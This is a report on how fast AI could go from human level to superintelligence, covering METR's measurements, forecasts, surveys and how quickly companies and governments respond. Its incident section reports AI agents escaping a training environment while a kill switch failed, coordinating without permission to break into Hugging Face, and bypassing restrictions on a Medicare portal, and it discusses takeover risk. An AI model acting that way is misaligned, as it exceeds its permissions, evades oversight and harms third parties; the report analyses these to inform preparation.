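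A bigger limitation is that a computer can check the answers to most of these tasks, and reinforcement learning works best on that kind of problem. METR has therefore added some tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Although Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving at tasks that are hard to score, models can't yet design a good test, which is a routine part of AI research.

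### What the companies count

OpenAI wrote in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The company says its researchers are writing code faster and running more experiments, but it doesn't expect overall progress to speed up as much.

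The results in the November edition, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), are uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. Some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents in a day.

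Anthropic's most quoted figure is that each engineer added eight times as much code to the company's products and systems in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out what the figure implies for research. In all of Kwa's economic models, a researcher's total output more than doubles if the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and that assumption is a large one, since an agent can easily write a hundred lines where a person would have written twenty.

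Tom's Hardware reports two more of Anthropic's measures. On the hardest and least precisely specified coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and by April 2026 an unreleased model had made it about 52 times as fast. This is progress on something useful for recursive self-improvement, but the task has a clear score and somebody has already decided what to optimise.

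### Naam's objection

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that METR's chart greatly overstates how well AI does on work inside companies. METR's trend, extended using models' scores on other tests, gives the best AI of September 2026 a time horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. That is 133 times the horizon OpenAI found for its own agents on its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one Google found (about 9 minutes). Comparing the same models reduces the gaps to 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts.

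Some of this gap comes from using an 80% success threshold. OpenAI's agents finish nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours, so their usual 50% horizon must be around two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. A tenfold gap is still large, but it is much smaller than a 133-fold gap.

Naam lists some objections from critics, including that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies whose data he used, and that some of the tasks may be impossible. The second objection could matter a lot. If 15% of the tasks that researchers hand to an agent are impossible, because the idea is wrong or a file is missing, the agent must finish 94% of the rest to succeed 80% of the time overall. With *b* at 1, this makes the 50% horizon eleven times as long as the 80% one, instead of the normal four times. For OpenAI, the ratio between the two horizons is about eleven or slightly higher.

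Impossible tasks don't explain the tenfold difference in 50% horizons, though, and Naam seems to be right about that difference. Real research is messier than METR's tests, and AI has to do real research before it can drive an intelligence explosion. His numbers are a good reason not to assume that an AI with a 27-hour horizon can do 27 hours of a researcher's job. They are weaker evidence that AI isn't speeding up research, because an agent that fails half the time can still save a lot of work if its user can spot the failures quickly.

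### METR's assessment of Anthropic

None of these measures gives the speed of AI progress as a whole. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best attempt so far to estimate it from inside a leading company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks interviewing some fifteen employees and going through internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

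The public estimate comes from Anthropic's capability index. METR compared how fast scores on the index rose before and after October 2025 and found that they had since risen 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

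Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. To explain that lower figure, METR suggests that the index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate their later improvement, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the 1.9 estimate is right, that means progress is about 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI. The reasons for the 80% figure are mostly secret. Anthropic could remove anything non-public from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in methods and details of possible bottlenecks. It said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers. Anthropic also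 dropped a planned check on how it divides its compute between safety and making models more capable.

METR did publish some of its other conclusions, including that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). But AI can't yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training on its own. Researchers with fast but unreliable AI assistants could well double their company's pace of progress long before those assistants could replace them.

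### How much faster the researchers must be working

To speed up overall progress this much, AI must have sped up researchers by much more, as Cotra (2026) explains step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. Progress comes from more training compute as well as better methods. If each used to contribute half, and compute is growing no faster than before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
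2. Better methods come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. Suppose the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by computing power. Labour must then rise by the square of the speed-up, which is four to nine times.
3. Good ideas have been getting used up faster as well, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's guess is about ten times.

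Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is close to the rough model's estimate. But people are bad at judging how much faster a tool makes them, so this only mildly supports the model. The second step also assumes that labour can partly replace experiments. If it can't, even ten times the labour would explain only part of the acceleration.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, uses the same result to test the argument that a shortage of chips for experiments will hold research back. Davidson concludes that the strictest version of this argument must be wrong, because progress nearly doubled although compute grew no faster. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and chips were 0.5, unlimited labour could speed up progress on methods at most twofold, and METR's estimate already implies about that much or more. An elasticity of 0.7 would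 allow a speedup of more than fivefold, so a bottleneck could still appear later.

Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research sooner, but is only moderately more confident that automation would then set off an intelligence explosion. A one-off doubling of speed doesn't prove that each round of improvement will be quicker than the last.

### Scaling, better methods and AI's own work

One challenge to METR's 80% figure comes from nostalgebraist, who points out that OpenAI's pace of improvement doubled in 2024, when the company had just introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents with that speed-up, because they were still too weak. If reasoning training explains it, the same could be true of the similar speed-up at Anthropic a year later. If AI's own work had caused a separate doubling, one might expect the best models to be improving four times as fast as before 2024, but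 they aren't.

METR agrees that causes other than AI probably mattered in late 2025. Its 80% figure applies to the acceleration that continued a year later, when the first burst from a new training method might have faded. The distinction is sensible, but the evidence for it is in the material Anthropic removed, so outsiders can't tell whether it answers nostalgebraist's objection. A second speed-up at OpenAI, which already had reasoning training, would be good evidence for METR's explanation.

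To estimate roughly how much this matters, we can assume that half of Anthropic's progress before October 2025 came from compute and half from human work on methods, with negligible help from AI, and that compute has contributed at the same rate since.

| Assumption about the current pace | More compute | Human work on methods | AI's own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times the old pace, AI causing 80% of the increase | 26% | 36% | 38% |
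| 1.4 times the old pace, AI causing 80% of the increase | 36% | 41% | 23% |
| 1.9 times the old pace, AI causing none of the increase | 26% | 74% | 0% |

In all three cases, simple scaling accounts for only about a quarter to a third of current progress. The real share could be higher if compute mattered more than methods before 2025. But METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so these measurements provide very little support for the argument that a working design need only be made bigger. They provide much more support for the route through AI research, if METR is right about AI's share.

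Time horizons support the same conclusion. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early this year, attributed their faster growth to reinforcement learning. It predicted that the growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer scale up reinforcement learning so cheaply. METR's November figure of 3.6 months shows no slowdown yet. Either companies can still scale up reinforcement learning, or something else, possibly AI's own work, has begun to replace it as the source of the growth.

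### Who would see a takeoff first

Anthropic's staff saw this acceleration well before anyone else could, because it is clear only when the company's unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at the public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump at Claude Mythos. Even well-informed outsiders had expected less acceleration. Greenblatt had predicted that AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

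A company's public statements can also differ from what it believes. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a great deal but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report, which METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under 2x. Anthropic considered a figure above 2x plausible but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97x.

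The difference matters because a doubling of the pace of progress is one of Anthropic's official warning signs. Its safety policy sets the threshold at twice the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI's work as a plausible cause of the speedup. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks it already had.

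A warning sign defined this way is bound to come late. The faster pace began around October 2025, and the first independent estimate appeared thirteen months later. By then, Anthropic had made about as much progress as it would have made in two years at the old pace. Another assessment could be quicker now that METR knows what to ask for. But if progress were ten times as fast as it used to be, about two years' worth of progress at the old pace would still occur during an eleven-week investigation.

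Tests of ability may also stop working when people need them most. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic became less sure of its August conclusion because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that better models no longer scored noticeably higher. METR has to keep adding longer tasks for the same reason, and hiring skilled people to spend a week or more on each one is slow and expensive.

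Measures of research work could give an earlier signal. Cotra calculates that researchers must become at least four times as productive before overall progress doubles, so their output should rise first. OpenAI now publishes figures on how much its staff use agents, how they spend their time and how many experiments they run. Those figures are easier to misread than test scores, as Anthropic's eightfold increase in code shows, and a company can stop publishing them at any time. For now, a government that wanted to know whether a takeoff had begun would mostly have to ask the companies.

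## Forecasts and surveys of how long the step would take

People have made many numerical forecasts, but they are guesses, because no AI has yet gone from human level to superintelligence. Many of them are about when human-level AI will arrive, not how long the step to superintelligence would then take. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2028 might think superintelligence will follow within months, or only after fifty years.

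### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) is the largest survey with a published answer on how long the step would take. The group emailed about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, offered them $50 each, and got 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%. The survey asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point, which it defined as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It then asked how likely it was that machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" would exist within two years of that point, and within thirty. Machines that were only "vastly cheaper" than humans also counted as vastly better.

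The median answers were 10% for two years and 60% for thirty years. Only 282 people answered, because AI Impacts gives most of its questions to a random subset of respondents. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that, on average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it.

A smooth curve through those two medians reaches 50% at around twenty years, which is a slow takeoff by Bostrom's definitions. The wording probably makes the interval look shorter than a full takeoff. The interval starts late because high-level machine intelligence is a higher bar than human-level AI, and it can end early because machines count even if they are only much cheaper than people.

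Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, compare these answers with those from two earlier rounds.

| Survey | People answering | Vastly better within 2 years | Within 30 years | Even odds of high-level machine intelligence by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 213 | 10% | 50% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 371 | 10% | 60% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 282 | 10% | 60% | 2047 |

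Between 2022 and 2023, surveyed researchers moved their forecast for human-level AI thirteen years earlier but didn't change their estimate of how long the step to superintelligence would take. In an older survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, from 2012 and 2013, the median estimate was also a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI, and a 75% chance within thirty. The most-cited AI researchers gave 5% and 50%, while people from conferences on general AI gave 15% and 90%.

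The two-year figure has stayed at 10% since before AlphaGo. Researchers may think that nothing they have seen since then bears on what happens after AI reaches human level. But 10% is also the sort of number people give when they haven't thought much about a question, and only about one in ten respondents in 2023 had taken a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

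AI Impacts asked 298 other respondents how likely it was that global technological progress would become dramatically faster, for example tenfold. Their median answers were 20% within two years of high-level machine intelligence and 80% within thirty. Both are higher than the figures for vastly better machines, so some researchers may expect large numbers of human-level AIs to transform technology before superintelligence exists.

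A third group of 299 judged the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI does nearly all research and speeds up technological progress more than tenfold in under five years. The argument was probably right according to 29%, and probably wrong according to 47%, while 24% thought the odds were about even. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but gave it a substantial chance.

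All of these answers predate reasoning models and coding agents. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, reported in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. "Sooner" refers to when advanced AI arrives, not to how long the step to superintelligence would take. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That shows how worried they are, but someone could hold that view with almost any estimate of the step's length.

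### Where the clock starts and stops

Forecasters on the website Metaculus have estimated how long this step would take. Their median estimate was 42 months when *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens) had forecasts from 283 people. It had fallen to 33 months by late October 2025, according to a related page (Barnett, 2020). This year the median is 28 months, from 357 forecasters. The middle half of the forecast runs from about 8 months to almost ten years.

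Weak AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a lower bar than human-level AI. Forecasters on the same site expect the first weakly general system in September 2027 and the first general one in November 2030. Adding the 28 months forecast between weak AGI and superintelligence to the first date gives January 2030, so the site's medians imply that superintelligence would arrive ten months before general AI. Different people answered each question, and medians don't have to add up. Still, 28 months can't be the time from human-level AI to superintelligence.

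Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, notices the same problem in public debate. People who expect AGI within a year or two tend to use the term for a less capable system, so they seem to expect a longer takeoff than they do. Suppose two people both expect superintelligence in 2031. One says AGI will arrive in 2027, meaning a very good office assistant, and the other says 2030, meaning a machine that can do any intellectual job. The first seems to expect a four-year takeoff and the second a one-year takeoff, though they may be predicting the same events.

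Cotra's main argument is about the choice of endpoint for a forecast. Many people who worry about AI and many who don't now give similar dates for AGI, but they disagree about how soon the physical world will change. To illustrate this disagreement, Cotra imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She then asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make in each calendar year.

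On the fast view, AI improves itself for some months while physical technology barely changes. The resulting superintelligence then takes months, weeks or even days to produce inventions that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, AI can speed up its own progress this much only after it has also automated the physical work it depends on, such as making chips. This takes years, and people would see factories changing before AI could do all of science. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the extreme risks expect no takeoff at all, and think AI might make research modestly faster or just keep it from slowing down.

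An estimate of how long the step would take therefore means little unless the forecaster says what an AI must have done to count as superintelligent. Going from human level to a system that can out-think everyone might take six months, while going from human level to one that has rebuilt the economy might take six years. A fast takeoff would also give much less visible warning, because someone watching factories and power stations would see almost nothing unusual until it was over.

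### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The most detailed estimates come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. It defines its milestones by what a leading AI company would choose to give up:

- **Automated Coder.** The company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, use this as the start of the takeoff.
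- **Superhuman AI Researcher.** The company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI.** The AI is better than the top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. Superintelligence, which has to be *far* better, lies somewhat beyond this.

The 18 months in Gan's scenario is the group's own estimate of the time from the first milestone to the third at full speed. That period starts before human-level AI, because a system that can write all of a company's code might still be a poor lawyer or manager. The part after human level would therefore take less than 18 months.

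Progress would also be much faster near the end of those 18 months. In Gan's model, the final AI does research ten times as fast as the first one on the same chips. Gan's equations imply that AI takes about 15 months to become three times as fast, and only three more to become ten times as fast. A government that only watched for the first year would have seen less than half of the speedup.

In August the group made its model more realistic by including the time needed to train a new AI before anyone can use the latest software improvements. This lowered the estimated chance of a very fast takeoff, as one would expect from Ord's argument about the length of each round.

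Then METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded within days in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of the group's forecasters now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and they put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest, had given only a 50% chance of the Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. If both milestones fall in 2027, they will be less than a year apart.

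Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's finding is evidence about automating AI research, which is only the first part of this path. People who expect a long interval usually accept that AI may soon do AI research well, but they think it will then have difficulty mastering fields where data is hard to collect and answers are hard to score. METR's report doesn't address that difficulty, so it shouldn't change their minds.

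Tadepalli is right that the November update gives good reasons to expect the takeoff to start sooner, but far weaker reasons to think it will be short. Kokotajlo replies that weaknesses such as needing too much data are research problems, which would "melt away relatively quickly" once AI sped up research. He may be right, but AI research done inside a data centre can't by itself supply ten years of results from a medical trial or show how a real company copes with a recession.

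### Christiano, Erdil and Kokotajlo in November 2026

Paul Christiano spent years arguing that AI takeoff would be gradual enough for its economic effects to serve as a warning. He now heads the Alignment Research Center, a safety research group, and recently joined OpenAI's board. Interviewed in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development continues without slowing. He defines superintelligence as AI that is much better than people at almost everything and, in Patel's summary, powerful enough to overthrow the government. He put the risk of AI taking over in the next year closer to 10% than 1%.

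Christiano's figure is a forecast of a date, but it also implies something about how long the step would take. If human-level AI doesn't exist yet, it would have to arrive and the whole takeoff would have to finish within twelve months for his forecast to come true. He must therefore give at least a one-in-three chance that the step takes less than a year.

Eleven days later, Kokotajlo discussed the same question with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked them how likely it was that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo said over 50%. Patel summarized Erdil's estimate as about 20%, though Erdil said "10-20%" over the next three years.

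They disagree mainly about the feedback loop behind a software intelligence explosion, which needs no extra chips. Erdil thinks such an explosion is possible, but that the evidence is too weak to make it likely that the loop would continue through many tenfold improvements and produce about ten years of progress in six months. His median date for full automation is 2040.

Both men thought the gap between their probabilities, 20% and 50%, was not huge. For planning, that is reasonable, because even a 20% chance of something this large within about two years would justify a great deal of preparation. But the odds at 50% are four times the odds at 20%, so the two men read the same evidence quite differently.

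Their predictions for 2027 are easier to check. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

Others have revised their forecasts in the same direction as Christiano. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports on experts who now think superintelligence could arrive as soon as next year. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects more revisions, including Patel’s new forecast of superintelligence by 2030. It also includes the views of many sceptics.

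These revisions are not independent pieces of evidence. Mowshowitz presents them as reactions to METR's report, and the AI Futures Project calls that report the biggest single influence on its update. If METR's estimate is too high, many of the new forecasts would be wrong too.

### How well the forecasters have done

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario, *AI 2027*, and found that progress on measurable quantities had gone at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. For example, they had predicted that AI would solve 85% of a set of real software problems by mid-2025, but the best system solved 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

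In the scenario, AI went from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The two men also expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly, so they forecast a takeoff from mid-2028 to mid-2030, lasting two years instead of the scenario's one.

Since then they have raised their estimate of the actual pace, first to about 75% and then, in August, to between 70 and 90%. By November, METR's figures implied that AI was speeding up research as much as the scenario had predicted it would five months later. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of that much acceleration at under 4%. So the group overestimated progress in 2025 and then underestimated how much AI would speed up research, the quantity its takeoff estimates depend on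 most.

The group's forecast dates have changed a lot. In February, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. By August their medians were November 2027 and January 2030, and by November both men expected a harder milestone in 2027. Lifland's August forecast had put 80% of the probability between June 2027 and October 2070, so his November forecast is near the early end of that range. The group's estimates of the interval have been much steadier, at one to two years, partly because so little evidence about it has come in.

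Larger groups of experts have mostly expected slower progress than occurred. The researchers in the 2023 survey gave AI an even chance of solving a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium problem, within 27 years, but it took three. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that its median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A model scored 33% on one set of the questions soon after the survey closed.

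The Forecasting Research Institute ran another survey in April and May 2026, of experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both groups expected the longest task AI could complete 80% of the time to be about three and a half hours long by the end of the year. METR's November results imply roughly seven hours.

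Accurately forecasting next year's test scores may not help much with predicting takeoff, though, because people can agree on those scores and still disagree about what happens once AI can do AI research. Epoch AI found that, in forecasts for 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast was about right on tests but too low on revenue.

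Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, find that the dates predicted for artificial general intelligence have moved earlier in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. They also warn that too few forecasts have been resolved to show whose probabilities can be trusted. No forecast of the length of a takeoff has been resolved, and the first will be resolved too late to be useful.

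### Simple scaling or self-improvement

All of the recent short estimates depend on AI improving AI. In the AI Futures Project's August update, for example, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that the Automated Coder would arrive when they were twenty times as fast. The extra speed then has to grow nineteenfold, which takes just over four doublings and gives a date of May 2028. This calculation doesn't use the size of the model. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo had guessed that no company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which was then a year old.

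Christiano's scenario for superintelligence within a year also depends on an intelligence explosion, and Erdil's 10 to 20% is his probability for the software loop. Metaculus and the AI Impacts question about vastly better machines do not specify how the step would happen, so some of those forecasters may have had simple scaling in mind.

The 2023 survey does contain a little support for scaling. AI Impacts asked how the past decade's progress would have changed if various inputs had been half as large. Researchers thought that a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress the most, and that less research effort or less progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least. But the differences were modest, and the answers concern progress below human level.

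## Records of how long people take to respond, and what they imply

The argument's fourth premise is that people notice, decide and act more slowly than developers can scale up an AI. Response times in recent cases range from 35 seconds to more than seven years, so they don't support a single answer. Much of the difference comes from what people had arranged before the trouble began.

A response comes in time only if

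time to notice + time to decide + time to act ≤ reaction time

A company that can act in seconds may therefore still be too late if it takes weeks to notice.

### How quickly OpenAI stopped its own models

On September 20, 2026, one of OpenAI's research models got out of a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand, so almost all of the delay came after the problem had been noticed.

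OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from that day until October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. During those 11 days it repaired the containment and retested it. It also decided not to resume training the model that had got out, and planned a new run with more work on alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend).

日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that by November 18, OpenAI could stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That is about 250 times faster than the two and a half hours in September, but it excludes the time needed to notice a problem and decide that it justifies stopping. OpenAI also announced the system 59 days after the failure, so the quick response depended on preparation that may have taken weeks.

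A quick response may not be enough, as an earlier incident shows. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests. Instead, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). On August 18 OpenAI announced that it was slowing down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the break-in and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might have reached its critical threshold for hacking ability. The company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*).

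A month later, the September model got out anyway. OpenAI had noticed the July problem, decided what to do and acted within weeks, but it hadn't fixed the weakness that let the September model out. If a response counts as finished only when it works, this one took at least until the autumn.

### How quickly governments responded

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. TechSpot reports that the Australian authorities didn't hear about it until September. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. It isn't clear how much of the delay came from OpenAI failing to notice the breach and how much from OpenAI being slow to report it. Either way, the government couldn't begin to respond for about three months.

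Legislation takes much longer. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force 39 months later, in August 2024. Suppliers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, originally had until August 2026 to comply. In July 2026 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed that date to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It also gave makers of products with built-in AI, such as medical devices, until August 2, 2028. If Europe doesn't postpone these duties again, the first set will start about six and a half years after the proposal, and the second just over seven years after it.

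The amendment took about eight months to pass, from November 2025 to July 2026. So European lawmakers can move faster when changing an existing law, though this change gave companies more time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

The AI Act was slow because nobody treated it as an emergency. The first US approval of a Covid vaccine is a fairer test, since officials were trying to hurry. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that the regulator held a key meeting almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One likely reason was a rule requiring at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. Officials could easily have changed that rule before the pandemic, but few would have had a reason to think about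 it.

Governments can decide very quickly when leaders already have the authority to act and agree that the danger is real, but sometimes they can meet a short deadline only by making a worse decision. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasted 13 days. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a hypothetical version ten times faster, in which the crisis ends in 31 hours and President Kennedy chooses his reply to the Soviet ultimatum in 20 minutes. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

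### Which responses would fit into a takeoff

The table compares these cases, along with METR's eleven-week investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, with takeoffs of four lengths. The comparison assumes that people get a clear warning on the first day of the takeoff and can still change the outcome until the last day.

| Response | Time taken | One week | Three months | Eighteen months | Ten years |
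|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's system carries out a halt order | 35 seconds | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| OpenAI notices the September escape and stops the run by hand | under 3 hours | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| OpenAI repairs its containment and resumes training | 11 days | no | yes | yes | yes |
| US regulator meets about a vaccine | almost a month | no | yes | yes | yes |
| METR investigates one company | 11 weeks | no | barely | yes | yes |
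| Australia hears about the Medicare breach | about 3 months | no | barely, if at all | yes | yes |
| EU amends the AI Act | about 8 months | no | no | yes | yes |
| EU passes the AI Act | 39 months | no | no | no | yes |
| EU's high-risk duties start | 6.6 to 7.3 years | no | no | no | yes |

In a week-long takeoff, only people inside the company could do much, and they would have to use systems and authority they already had. They might be able to start a pause, as OpenAI did on the day of the September escape. If the pause held, the takeoff would take longer than a week, and slower responses would become possible. If the AI could get around the pause, or another company carried on, the pause would add much less time.

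A three-month takeoff would leave time for an emergency government decision, but probably not for a new law. Eighteen months, the AI Futures Project's estimate, is long enough for a quick amendment to the EU's AI Act, but less than half the time the EU needed to pass the Act itself. A ten-year takeoff would leave time for all of these responses, though the slowest would take most of the decade.

So the fourth premise is false for a prepared company switching off its own model, but true for a legislature starting from scratch if the takeoff lasts less than about three years. In cases between these, whether the premise is true depends on how early the warning comes.

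### Whether anyone recognises the warning

The table overstates the time available to respond because it assumes that warning arrives on the first day, and real warnings come later. In Gan's detailed model of the eighteen-month takeoff, AI covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months, which also carry three quarters of the total danger. A government that recognised the problem only then would have no more time to react than in a three-month takeoff.

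The last moment to act can also come before superintelligence arrives. Mowshowitz defines a "Point of No Return" as the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and expects people to lose their influence gradually. This might happen, for example, when an AI has copied itself outside its developer's control, or when a government depends on a system it can't safely turn off. A plan that uses the arrival of superintelligence as its deadline could then be months late.

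Some warnings are much easier to recognise than others. A model has either reached the internet or it hasn't, so OpenAI could set an alarm for that and check it within minutes. But AI speeding up AI research is a trend, and people can argue for months about whether it has passed a threshold. METR took eleven weeks to estimate how much Anthropic's progress had sped up, and people still disagree about whether the company has crossed its own warning threshold.

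Outsiders also depend on what companies tell them. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic chose to publish this figure in September. Companies use their newest systems internally first, so a company could automate much of its research before anyone outside knew. Chan and colleagues argue that existing reporting laws either cover internal use poorly or don't specify what companies have to measure.

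The Medicare breach had the same problem on a small scale. OpenAI had a warning in June, at least in principle, but the Australian government did not have one until September. Faster decisions by ministers could not have recovered the months in between.

As AI research speeds up, AI also advances further during a delay of the same length. Using central estimates of how hard it is to keep finding improvements, Chan and colleagues calculate that full automation could make AI progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks, and about five months of progress would happen during a 15-day notice period for a meeting.

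### Why a short takeoff calls for preparation

In Alexander's slow scenario, people have fifty years to work alongside AI of roughly human ability, and he sees little point in planning for it now. The opposite conclusion follows for a short takeoff:

1. If a takeoff lasts three months, people have at most three months between a warning and the last useful moment to act.
2. Some useful responses take longer than that even if people hurry, such as passing a law, training inspectors or negotiating a treaty.
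3. These responses can help only if people start them before the takeoff, or do the slow parts beforehand and leave only a quick step for later.

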